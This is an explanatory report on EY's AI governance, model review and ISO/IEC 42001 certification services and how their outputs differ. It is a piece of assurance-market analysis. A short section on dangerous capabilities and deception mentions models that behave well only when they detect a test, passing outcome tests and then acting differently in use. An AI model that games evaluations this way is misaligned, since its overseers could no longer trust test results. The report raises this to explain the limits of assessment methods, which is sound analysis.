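# EY's AI assurance and governance assessments: the services, the methods and the difference from a financial audit

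## What EY offers and what each service produces

EY, the brand name of Ernst & Young, is one of the world's four largest accounting networks. Its member firms carry out legally required audits of companies' financial statements and advise on tax, strategy and technology. More recently, they have begun to sell reviews of artificial intelligence. Some of these reviews look at how a company manages its AI, including who approves new tools, who keeps the list of tools in use, and who is responsible when one fails. Others test a single model, or compare a company's arrangements with a law or a standard. Sellers and buyers tend to call all of these services "AI audit" or "AI assurance". These labels are unhelpful because the services produce quite different documents, some of which support much stronger conclusions than others.

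Most of the benchmarks come from three outside texts. ISO/IEC 42001 is the 2023 international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI. Organisations can be certified against it. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on AI, and its main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools. Assurance, in the strict sense, is work in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence, compares a subject with stated benchmarks, called criteria, and reports a conclusion to the people who will use it.

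### Who sells the work

The name EY can mean the whole global network or any of the firms that belong to it, and each firm is legally separate from the others (EY, 2024). The network's central body, Ernst & Young Global Limited, is a UK company limited by guarantee and does not serve clients. A client who wants an AI review therefore contracts with a national firm, such as Ernst & Young LLP in the United States, and what the US firm advertises does not bind the firm in Lisbon or Mumbai.

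The department behind the offer also varies. In *How are organizations addressing AI risks to reshape their governance?*, EY Portugal presents AI governance through Technology Risk, the group that reviews IT systems and their controls. In *The governance and accountability gap in AI adoption*, EY India covers it through Forensic & Integrity Services.

Several EY departments in one country may compete for the same buyer. In the United States, consulting is one of them. A senior manager in EY's Technology Consulting practice in Denver reviews clients' existing AI governance practices, according to Simpplr's event page *EY: Turning AI policy into practice*. Tax is another. EY publishes a template control framework for AI among its tax material, and in March EY (2026) advertised the AI governance module of its Digital Trust Platform there. A client uses this software to keep an inventory of its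 AI systems and agents, assess their risks and write model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model is for and how it behaves. EY also offers legal services where local law allows. EY CertifyPoint, a certification body in Amsterdam with its own legal identity, issues certificates.

The name of EY's Assurance department causes confusion because "an assurance service from EY" can mean any service the department sells, even one that produces no assurance conclusion. EY's *Assurance Services* shows that the US department covers auditing, forensics, support for finance departments, climate and sustainability work, and Technology Risk. Much of that work is advice. Technology Risk was not always part of Assurance; EY (2024) announced plans in May of that year to align about 9,000 Technology Risk professionals with the department. A buyer who needs a conclusion that outsiders can rely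 on has to ask explicitly for an assurance conclusion.

### Three types of assessment, and what gets in their way

EY's fullest public account of the field is a policy paper, EY's *AI assessments*, which it produced with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). It came out in the summer of 2025; Accountancy Age's *EY and ACCA urge stronger AI checks to bridge trust gaps* (2025) covered it on 5 August. EY and ACCA use "AI assessment" as an umbrella for any structured evaluation of a defined subject that ends in an outcome, judgment or conclusion. Under it they place three types:

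- A governance assessment checks whether an organisation has suitable policies, processes and people to manage its AI.
- A conformity assessment checks whether an AI system or organisation meets a stated law, regulation or standard.
- A performance assessment measures how well a system does its job, usually in numbers: its accuracy, its reliability, its treatment of different groups.

EY and ACCA acknowledge that the types overlap. An assessment of a management system against ISO/IEC 42001 concerns both governance and conformity. New York City's Local Law 144 mixes the types differently, by combining a legal duty with measurement. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit, in which the auditor calculates selection or scoring rates across categories such as race, ethnicity and sex.

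The difference between governance and performance matters most to people who rely on the result, because evidence about one is little help in judging the other. A company can have an AI policy, a committee and a complete inventory while its recruitment model ranks applicants badly, or it can have an accurate model that nobody supervises.

EY and ACCA acknowledge weaknesses in current assessments. The first concerns purpose. With a recruitment tool that ranks applicants, the employer may want to know whether it finds good candidates, whereas a regulator cares whether it disadvantages a protected group. The second concerns what is assessed. An assessor could examine the whole system, including its training data, algorithms and safeguards, or only the rankings it produces. These two assessments differ greatly in cost and in what they can reveal.

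Method and criteria are harder. "Fairness", "trustworthiness" and "transparency" are too vague to test against until someone defines them, and the paper warns that vague criteria may make assurance difficult to provide. It describes suitable criteria as relevant, objective, measurable and complete. For the recruitment tool, a criterion might be a set ratio between the selection rates of two groups, measured over a set period on specified data. Two competent assessors could then reach the same answer, or at least see why they disagree.

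Another obstacle is finding qualified assessors, who need technical knowledge of AI and skill in assessment, must answer to a professional body or code, and must be free of conflicts of interest. A model's results may also change over time, known as model drift, so a finding that is accurate in March can be misleading by September. Tests are also hard to repeat because AI outputs vary.

EY has an interest in this diagnosis. Several of the paper's EY contributors lead its AI assurance or responsible AI work, and the remedies they point to include accountants' own ethics code and assurance standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised). But the obstacles are real, and they apply to EY's services as much as to other providers'.

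### What the client receives

The three types describe what an assessor examines but do not determine what the client receives. EY and ACCA observe that some assessments give an explicit opinion or conclusion, while others only summarise the procedures performed. Sorting assessments by output is more useful to people who must buy or rely on them.

| Service | Output | Intended reader | Must the assessor be independent? |
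|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness or maturity assessment | Scored gap report with recommendations | Management and the board | No |
| Technical model review | Test results and findings on one system | The system's owner and risk managers | Not for internal use; some laws demand it |
| Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate for the management system | Customers and business partners | Yes |
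| Assurance engagement | Report with a reasonable or limited assurance conclusion | The users for whom the practitioner writes it | Yes |

A gap report is advisory. The adviser scores the organisation against a framework, lists what is missing and suggests fixes. EY's *Assurance Services* says that an AI readiness assessment can identify gaps in governance and controls before an AI system goes live. The report is useful to the manager who has to close the gaps, but it gives a customer or regulator little to rely on, because the adviser expresses no independent opinion on the arrangements under review and may have helped to design them.

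A technical review can examine one model in far more depth but leave out everything around it. Whether the reviewer must be independent depends on who will read the review. A bank may ask its own staff, or a consultant who also advises it, to test a credit model for internal purposes, but New York's law requires an independent third party for the hiring tools it covers. EY and ACCA note that the EU AI Act, by contrast, relies on self-assessment and requires third parties only for certain applications.

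Certificates and assurance reports are both meant for outsiders, and they can cover the same subject. A certification body can audit a management system against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate attesting that the system meets the standard. An assurance practitioner could examine the same system against the same standard under ISAE 3000 (Revised) and write a report with a conclusion, an example that EY and ACCA work through in an appendix. An assurance report can give either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is the higher level of confidence and requires more evidence.

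### From plans in 2025 to announcements in 2026

EY used the phrase "AI assurance" before any broad launch to clients. In May 2024, it announced a framework of that name for its own professionals (EY, 2024).

Kissin (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch AI assurance services. Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, said the firm was "still quite a way away" from being able to give unequivocal assurance over an AI model. Morgan explained that an audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured did not work as expected, and that models keep changing as they take in data, so they will not always react the same way to the same situation. Morgan thought none of the other large firms was ready either.

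City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools* soon turned Morgan's remark into a statement that EY UK was a long way from launching its offer. But Morgan had been talking about how strong a conclusion an assessor could honestly give. A firm can sell governance reviews, control testing and model checks for years without vouching for a model as a whole.

That is roughly what EY later announced. On 7 April, EY (2026) introduced "new AI assurance services" for audit and non-audit clients. The services cover AI diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls, and EY says they help organisations assess their readiness, manage AI risks and support accountability. Readiness work belongs in the advisory row of the table, whichever department sells it. In the same release, EY called the complexities of providing assurance on AI "dynamic and still emerging" and did not claim to give the unequivocal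 assurance that Morgan had ruled out ten months earlier.

The US firm draws the line between present and future more clearly, though a hurried reader could miss it. Among its current services EY lists reports on a service provider's controls (known as SOC reports), attestation, ISO certification services and assessments of IT systems. None of these is specific to AI. A separate article, EY's *Building trust through assurance in an AI-driven world*, sets out nine "emerging assurance services". They include:

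- independent evaluation of how a company develops, tests and maintains a new AI platform
- verification that outside AI suppliers follow sound security, privacy and governance practices
- monitoring of existing systems for drift
- algorithmic audits, which examine whether a system produces reliable outcomes
- oversight of AI agents that take decisions without a human in between

Most of the article is written as a forecast, in which innovation and experience "will give rise to" these categories, businesses "will need" evaluations and stakeholders "will demand" oversight. Individual EY firms may already do some of this work for particular clients, but the article is evidence of where the US firm expects demand, and a buyer should not treat it as a catalogue of current services. Some of the nine categories are not about assuring AI. "Transaction-level assurance", for example, uses real-time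 analytics to catch duplicate payments and missing approvals.

### The White House Accord and the autumn of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence then created a new opportunity for EY. President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

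EY responded within two days. *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 October, told enterprises to build trust through governance, controls, independent assurance and board oversight, a list that closely follows the accord. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) followed on 4 November with advice for directors. EY published it under Assurance, although one of its authors is a partner in Risk Consulting. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023), a US service page, similarly says that accountability starts with evidence, controls and human oversight. These publications state what EY thinks companies need and show that EY wants the work, but they do not add a new kind of output to the table.

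The accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor for the external layer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One of Desai's examples is a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the omission is still serious.

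On 28 April, EY (2026) launched Forward Deployed Engineers in the UK and Ireland, senior AI engineers who design, build and run AI inside client projects. On 19 November, EY (2026) introduced *Assurance* Forward Deployed Engineers in the United States, a role within the Assurance practice that combines assurance fundamentals with AI and engineering skills. The job titles are nearly the same, but engineers who build a client's system cannot then assess it independently. Since August, EY (2026) has also marketed a portfolio of "Integrated Solutions". The brand on a proposal is little guide to which firm and practice will do the work, so a client should ask about that and about whether any part of EY built or advised on the system.

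### AI in EY's own audits

Much of what EY publishes about AI and assurance concerns the AI that its auditors use to examine financial statements. Most of the April release is about this. EY is putting a system of AI agents into EY Canvas, its audit platform, and expects the system to support all audit activities by 2028. The release's figures of 130,000 professionals and 160,000 audit engagements describe that project, and EY does not state there how many AI reviews it has sold. Experience with AI tools may well help EY's staff question a client's tools, but an audit that uses AI produces an opinion on the financial statements, not on the client's AI.

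### Prices, clients and sample reports

EY gives no prices, client names or sample reports for its AI assurance services in the April release or on the US firm's pages about them. A buyer therefore cannot tell from these how many days of testing a review includes, how EY words a finding, or whom it allows to read and rely on the result. The buyer has to get those answers from the proposal and the engagement letter, and can reasonably request a redacted report from an earlier job before signing either.

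## How EY assesses AI governance and reviews models

EY publishes far more about its methods than about its results. Its clearest outline of governance work is a short 2025 paper, *Three key steps for artificial intelligence (AI) governance*. In it, EY advises companies to define AI risk, build a set of controls and then run risk assessments. The paper is partly an advertisement, and readers have to contact EY for the full framework, but it shows what EY's advisers look for and in what order.

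### Step one: define AI risk

EY suggests starting with the kind of loss a company wants to prevent and what could allow it to happen. Its working definition of AI risk covers harm and uncertainty that arise when people fail to develop, distribute or use AI responsibly and lawfully. That is too general to guide anyone's daily work, so EY breaks it down into seven risk drivers. Each is a failure to do one of the following:

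1. provide or choose AI that people can understand and explain, and that is fair, dependable, secure, sustainable and careful with personal data
2. manage the datasets that the AI uses, within legal and ethical standards
3. assess the harm that AI could do to people, society or the environment
4. monitor the AI's operation and impact continuously
5. inform the people whom the AI affects, or obtain their consent
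6. understand and comply with the relevant AI laws
7. handle requests, complaints and incidents promptly and effectively

EY drew these drivers from several sources, including the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the OECD's AI principles. Most of them concern the organisation's conduct, and only the first deals mainly with the qualities of the AI.

### Step two: build the control framework

The next step is a template of controls, which EY divides into ten domains:

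1. AI risk control framework: oversight that fits the company's existing risk management
2. IT governance and operations: procedures and training within IT risk management
3. AI inventory: a record of each system's purpose, scope and risk level
4. AI risk assessment: standard assessments of potential harms
5. Rights management: notices, consent, objections to decisions, and intellectual property
6. Data governance and risk: controls over the data that trains and runs the AI
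7. Model cards and technical documentation: each model's purpose, data, performance and possible biases
8. AI conformity and resilience monitoring: checks that systems are fit for purpose and meet regulatory requirements
9. Third-party oversight: risks in the AI supply chain
10. Incidents and complaints: how the company identifies, manages and reports them

The domains contain 34 sub-domains, or specific operational controls. EY does not publish these, though it offers to go through them with interested companies. Their absence matters because an assessor would have to decide at the sub-domain level what is good enough. For example, the public description of an "AI inventory" fits both a spreadsheet that someone updates once a year and an automated register that stops unlisted systems from going live.

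Conformity and resilience monitoring is the control that comes closest to testing whether AI works, but even this one EY describes as policies, procedures and protocols for carrying out checks. An adviser could read only the policy, or could also ask for the last five test reports and see whether anyone acted on them. A client should ask which of these the fee covers.

### Step three: run risk assessments

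The company then assesses individual systems. EY sorts the questions into six categories:

- parties and roles: who is involved in the system's lifecycle, and who is responsible for what
- system characteristics: its architecture, algorithms and operating parameters
- data requirements: inputs, outputs, sources and quality
- purpose and use: the intended uses and objectives
- individual impact: effects on people and communities, including unfairness
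- safety protocols: tools and checklists for monitoring compliance

EY adapts its default questions to each client and uses the answers to decide which controls need attention first.

EY's governance software, the Digital Trust Platform, makes this step routine. EY configures it for the client and can connect it to the tools employees use to write prompts or build AI agents. An employee enters a proposed use and receives "stop/go/consult" guidance. The risk team sees the underlying assessment, which the software maps to responsible AI principles and the control framework.

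EY's brochure attributes the guidance to an "advanced reasoning engine" but does not give the rules that separate a "go" from a "consult". The guidance also depends on what the employee enters. Someone who enters "document search" for a tool that ranks job applicants might get a "go" that they would not get with an accurate description. A buyer can test for this by describing the same use in several ways. The buyer should also consider whether using EY's software would prevent EY from later giving independent assurance over the controls.

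### The UK readiness assessment

EY's UK firm sells a quicker assessment of the whole organisation. EY's *Responsible AI services* describes it as a "snapshot" of readiness to manage AI risk and comply with regulation. The assessment covers six categories: AI strategy, policies and procedures, governance and accountability, training and awareness, ethical AI foundations, and third-party risk. The client receives a report with a maturity level for each category, next steps and a roadmap linked to the EU AI Act. EY's staff discuss the findings with the client and agree on how to proceed.

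That makes it advisory work, and its value depends on what evidence a client needs for each maturity level, which EY does not explain on the page. EY's *How internal audit can govern AI risks and promote compliance* suggests questions for internal auditors that give some idea of how much this evidence could vary. One question is whether the organisation has an AI risk policy, which a single document can answer. Another is how the organisation inventories, approves and tracks its use of AI. To answer that properly, an auditor would have to follow some real systems through the process, including AI that a supplier added in a software update without announcing it.

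### How the domains fit the NIST framework

The NIST AI RMF organises AI risk management into four functions. EY names the framework as one source for its risk drivers, but the three-step paper does not match EY's ten domains to these functions. The matches below are therefore an interpretation that neither EY nor NIST has endorsed.

| NIST function | What the organisation does | Closest EY domains |
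|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and accountability | Risk control framework; IT governance; inventory; third-party oversight |
| Map | Establishes a system's purpose, context and possible effects | Risk assessment; rights management; data governance |
| Measure | Tests and tracks the system's risks and performance | Conformity and resilience monitoring; model cards |
| Manage | Prioritises risks and responds to them | Incidents and complaints |

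Some domains belong in more than one row. Third-party oversight, for instance, includes setting rules for suppliers and responding when one causes a problem. The "measure" row needs the most care because a model card only lists measurements someone has already made.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary, so each organisation adapts its outcomes to its own circumstances. NIST set no pass mark and does not certify organisations against the framework. A claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is therefore the judgment of whoever wrote it, and a reader needs to know who that was and what they checked.

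### Model review and the bank supervisors' guidance

A model review checks whether a particular model works. EY's most detailed public method comes from banking, where supervisors have long expected firms to manage model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. EY's *Supervisory expectations and sound model risk management practices*, from about 2020, builds on SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance.

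On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. EY had expected regulators to define "model" broadly, so a proposal that relies on EY's older paper needs updating.

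Regulators soon turned to the excluded systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating that use, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework's 16 components include extensions to model risk management, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

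In the UK, the main text is SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It is for firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their regulatory capital. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to any technology. Since April 2026, these firms have also had to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23, under the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026). The PRA has since updated SS1/23, and the current version is on the Bank of England's website.

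A reviewer can use the same method outside banking, but the client has to agree to the standards because none of this guidance binds an employer or a hospital.

### How a model review proceeds

A reviewer first has to find the models. EY recommends a single company-wide definition of an AI model, training for developers and regular checks of what developers are building. Each inventory entry should record details such as the model's data inputs and how often it retrains. EY also sells inventory software, which its *One inventory* describes as a single register for traditional and AI models.

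The next step is tiering, which determines how closely each model is examined. The Federal Reserve bases a model's materiality on its purpose and on how much the business depends on its output. Inherent risk is separate from materiality and rises with complexity, weak data and the number of assumptions. EY also considers features typical of AI, such as opacity and frequent retraining, and warns that annual reviews may be too infrequent for models that change quickly.

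The reviewer then examines conceptual soundness, which means whether the design makes sense for the job. The reviewer asks why the developers chose a complex AI model over a simpler technique, and whether anyone can explain its outputs. EY describes several ways to investigate this, such as measuring how much each input affects the model's predictions, either overall or for one person. A reviewer can also train a simpler "surrogate" model to imitate the complex one and study that instead, although the imitation may be imperfect.

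The reviewer checks the data separately, including where it came from and whether the live system will receive data of the same kind and quality. One common fault is leakage, in which an input reveals the answer the model is supposed to predict, so the model performs very well in testing but badly in use. The reviewer also looks for groups that the training data over- or under-represents.

Fairness has several mathematical definitions. Demographic parity means that the model selects the same proportion of each group. Equalised odds means that people with the same true outcome, such as those who would do the job well, have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Predictive parity means that a given prediction is equally reliable for each group. EY points out that a model cannot satisfy all such criteria at once, which is generally true when the underlying rates differ between groups.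 The client therefore has to choose and justify a definition before any test, with advice from its compliance staff.

Outcome tests compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the errors exceed limits the company has set, it may have to adjust or rebuild the model. The Federal Reserve expects the same discipline for models from outside suppliers, but acknowledges that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methodology.

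After approval, the company monitors the model for drift. EY's *AI Models Ongoing Monitoring*, an undated discussion paper, distinguishes several kinds. Data drift is a change in the inputs. For a CV-screening tool, for example, this happens if applicants start writing their CVs with AI. Prediction drift is a shift in the outputs, such as the tool beginning to reject twice as many people. Concept drift means that the relationship the tool learned no longer holds, for example because a qualification has stopped predicting good performance.

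EY's paper describes one test for data drift in text and other unstructured data. The analyst labels old records 0 and new records 1, then trains a second model to tell them apart. If the model can do this reliably, the data has changed. For performance, EY suggests two error limits, α₁ and α₂. An error below α₁ is acceptable, and one between α₁ and α₂ triggers an alert with a recommended response. The company first looks for faulty data or a technical problem, then considers retraining the model and, if that fails, redesigning it. EY doesn't set values for α₁ and α₂, so two companies could follow its framework and tolerate very different error rates.

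### Dangerous capabilities and deception

EY does not appear to have published any tests for dangerous capabilities in advanced models, such as helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or for deceptive behaviour, such as behaving well only when the model detects a test. Its papers on governance, model risk and monitoring contain neither kind of test. EY firms may do such work privately, but a buyer should ask to see the method.

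The methods above would be a poor substitute for a capability test, which checks what a model could do outside its intended job. Outcome tests measure only how well it does that job. A model that recognised the test conditions could also pass an outcome test and then behave differently in use. These limits matter little for a simple credit-scoring model but a great deal when a company gives AI agents access to its systems.

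### An invented example: the CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer buys a CV-screening tool and commissions a readiness assessment covering EY's six UK categories. The employer, the five-point scale and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Category | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy | 4 |
| Policies and procedures | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 |
| Training and awareness | 4 |
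| Ethical AI foundations | 4 |
| Third-party risk | 1 |

The scores add up to 20, for a mean of 3.3. The tool comes from a supplier, so third-party risk is probably the most important category here, and the employer has failed it. A director who saw only the mean might conclude that the employer was doing reasonably well. The report should show every score, and the employer should set a minimum for each category that good marks elsewhere cannot offset.

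Suppose a reviewer examines the tool's decisions and finds that it selected 48 of 120 applicants from one group (40%) and 30 of 120 from another (25%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.625, well below the 0.8 that US employers commonly use as a warning line. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to select 39 people from the second group. If the tool gave both groups the same chance, a gap at least this large would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

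The ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the groups may have differed in relevant qualifications. This is difficult to check because the employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The employer would need to examine the tool's inputs and training data, but its score of 1 for third-party risk suggests that it may have no contractual right to see them. The governance assessment could therefore help explain why the employer cannot investigate the gap. However, none of the six scores would have revealed the gap, which could exist even if the employer had scored 5 in every category.

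### EY's survey evidence that governance pays

EY supports its case for this work with surveys of executives. The first Responsible AI Pulse survey, from March and April 2025, covered 975 senior leaders in 21 countries. EY (2025) reported that 72% had "integrated and scaled AI" in most or all initiatives, but only a third of companies had protocols for every part of EY's responsible AI framework.

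In a second survey that year, of nearly 1,000 executives, companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than less prepared ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. More than three in five organisations surveyed had lost at least $1 million to AI-related risks. EY announced the results under a headline that linked responsible AI governance to "better business outcomes".

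The AI Risk and Governance Survey followed in September 2026. Neely (2026) reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion. About 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. Of the companies that put deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions.

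In December, EY and Oxford Economics published a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% let AI agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

These surveys are useful evidence of what executives report. The September figures also support a criticism of shallow assessments, because if 98% of companies have a policy, checking for one barely distinguishes good governance from bad. But the sample of 202 people is small. Even if EY had chosen them at random, the 47% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

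The surveys do not show that assessments work. Each covers a single point in time, and companies that write AI principles may also have better managers, larger budgets or less risky uses of AI, any of which could explain the 30% difference. Companies that report fewer risks may simply be detecting fewer. The executives' judgment is also in doubt, because when EY asked them to identify the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse.

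A company can have AI principles without having had an assessment. The 92% figure is more relevant because it concerns actual reviews, but it does not measure how serious the problems were or how many the reviews missed. EY also sells AI governance services, and Jackson and McLain (2026), who present the September survey for EY in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, both hold senior AI roles in its assurance business. EY therefore has a reason to ask questions whose answers favour more governance work, though that does not make the figures wrong. A more convincing study would follow similar AI deployments, randomly assign some to a review, and have someone outside EY count the later failures in both groups.

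## How EY prepares companies for ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

EY helps companies prepare for ISO/IEC 42001 certification and for the declaration of conformity that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but its advisers cannot issue either document. The system's provider signs the declaration. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from a certification body, and EY's own, EY CertifyPoint, offers it.

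### The route to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

EY's *ISO Management System Certification, Implementation, and Training* describes one process for all the ISO management standards that EY works with, including ISO/IEC 42001. An adviser starts with a gap analysis against the standard and might find that the company approves new AI tools carefully but never reviews them afterwards.

The company then identifies the risks its AI creates and chooses controls to address them. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 offers 38 reference controls, on subjects such as data quality, impact assessments and suppliers. The company lists which controls it has adopted or excluded, and why, in a statement of applicability. An employer that buys all its AI could reasonably exclude some controls on building models. If it excluded the controls on suppliers, its customers should want to know why, so they should ask for the statement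 as well as the certificate.

Before the outside audit, the company must run an internal audit to check that people follow the system it has written down. EY helps prepare the documents and the staff. EY's own ten control domains cover many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001, but the outside auditor tests against the standard.

Companies that would rather do the work themselves can send staff on a course. EY's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Implementor & Auditor Certification* (2026) advertises five days of training, including the exam to qualify as a lead implementer and lead auditor.

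### What EY CertifyPoint audits

According to EY CertifyPoint's *Certification approach and conditions* (2025), certification begins with an application, a proposal and a signed agreement. The initial audit then has two stages. Stage 1 mainly covers the design of the management system and the company's readiness for stage 2, which covers the system's effectiveness. For example, an auditor might read the procedure for approving AI tools in stage 1, then in stage 2 pick several tools already in use and ask for their approval records. CertifyPoint's director then consults the lead auditor and decides whether to certify the company.

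According to EY CertifyPoint's *Building trust and driving excellence through management systems*, the initial audit takes place in year 1 and surveillance audits follow in years 2 and 3. A certificate is typically valid for three years, after which the company needs recertification. CertifyPoint can withdraw it earlier if the company leaves major failings uncorrected, delays a surveillance audit or misuses the logo. A company that lets its certificate expire has six months to complete the outstanding work. After that, it must repeat at least stage 2.

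The certificate covers a management system within a stated scope. A software company could certify the division that makes its recruitment tool and leave out the one that makes its credit-scoring tool, so a customer has to read the scope. Even within the scope, the certificate does not show that any particular model is accurate or fair. In line with this, EY's May 2024 rules for CertifyPoint barred certified companies from putting CertifyPoint's marks on products or their packaging.

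An auditor may still ask about a model that has caused harm. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, requires audit teams to have relevant technical knowledge. The teams must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people to the responsible part of the management system, according to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board. If a recruitment tool had wrongly rejected hundreds of applicants, the auditors could ask why the company's monitoring missed it.

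### Accreditation and certified clients

Accreditation means an outside body, usually national, has checked a certifier's competence and impartiality. It covers particular standards, so a certifier can be accredited for information security but not for AI.

EY's public pages do not show that CertifyPoint is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2024, EY referred readers to two registrations with the Dutch accreditation council, the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), but its list of certification services did not include ISO/IEC 42001. The 2025 brochure lists the standard under "areas of experience" and says that several national bodies accredit CertifyPoint, but it does not specify what those accreditations cover. EY's current page asks readers to contact the firm for accreditation details.

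By November 2025, BSI, a competing certifier, had obtained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from both the RvA and its UK counterpart (BSI, 2025). A buyer should therefore ask CertifyPoint for the accreditation certificate and its scope, and check both with the accreditation body.

EY also does not name any ISO/IEC 42001 clients on its CertifyPoint pages. CertifyPoint keeps a list of its active and expired certificates but does not publish it there. Someone who wants to check a certificate can contact CertifyPoint or search IAF CertSearch, an international database. Both methods work well for checking a supplier's claim, but it is hard to use them to find out how many AI certificates CertifyPoint has issued.

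### Advice and certification under one brand

CertifyPoint states that it gives no advisory services, but adds in its brochure that the auditors who work with it "are EY advisors" with experience implementing these standards. EY carries out the advisory projects, and CertifyPoint cannot certify areas where EY has helped with implementation.

ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". These rules apply to CertifyPoint itself. A separate EY firm that advises the same client is covered by the general certifier rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which the NABCB checklist reproduces. Under those rules, consultancy by a related body is a significant threat to impartiality, and the recognised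 remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying the system.

On paper, EY's safeguard is stricter than that, because the brochure sets no date after which CertifyPoint may certify EY's work. The safeguard prevents the most obvious conflict, in which EY designs a system and then declares it sound. CertifyPoint also requires its staff to sign independence declarations, and its director, not the audit team, decides on certification.

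The word "areas" is unclear. Suppose an EY firm set up a client's information security system last year, and the client now wants CertifyPoint to certify its AI management system. The two systems would probably share procedures for access, incidents and suppliers, but EY does not explain whether it would treat the two systems as one area or two. A client should settle this before hiring EY as an adviser, since it may need a different certifier later.

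The auditors' consulting work can create a less obvious conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars consultants from auditing a client they have advised, with two years as the recognised gap, but lets them audit other companies. Their experience of implementation probably makes them better at spotting a system that exists only on paper, but they may work for a business that hopes to sell the audited company something else. A client can ask for the auditors' names and employers, and for a list of all the work EY has recently done for it.

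ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not allow a certifier's activities to be marketed as linked with those of a consultancy. Yet EY describes its help as running from the gap analysis to "the certification itself", and offers both readiness advice and CertifyPoint's certificates on the same page. A reader could easily conclude that one team does everything. EY does not claim there that using both would make certification easier or cheaper, which the standard specifically prohibits. An accreditation body would have to judge whether the page breaks the broader rule.

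Two of CertifyPoint's smaller services also need care:

- **Gap assessments.** The brochure offers an optional "gap-assessment audit" before the initial audit. For ISO/IEC 42001, a certifier may do preliminary work only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready. It may not recommend specific solutions or use the work to justify a shorter certification audit.
- **Training.** A certifier may teach public courses that contain only generic information. EY says that CertifyPoint's courses respond to the learning needs of "an organization or an individual", but a course for one company would fall outside that exception if the company were also an ISO/IEC 42001 client.

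### EY's AI Act maturity assessment

EY's *EU AI Act Maturity Assessment* advises companies to start by registering every AI application they use and giving each a risk rating. EY's team, which includes lawyers, then assesses how ready the company is and where it should concentrate its efforts. The team also examines specific systems in depth against the Act's requirements. EY does not publish the maturity scale or say how it chooses those systems.

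A mistake in the risk rating would undermine every later step. EY uses three risk classes: unacceptable, high and lower. The European Commission's *AI Act* uses four, because it separates limited risk from minimal or no risk.

A supplier whose system has a use on the high-risk list may still argue that the system poses no significant risk. It must document that argument before selling the system, and national authorities should be able to request the document under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, as CV-screening tools generally do. An adviser cannot properly classify a system by accepting the supplier's "not high-risk" label without reading the reasoning.

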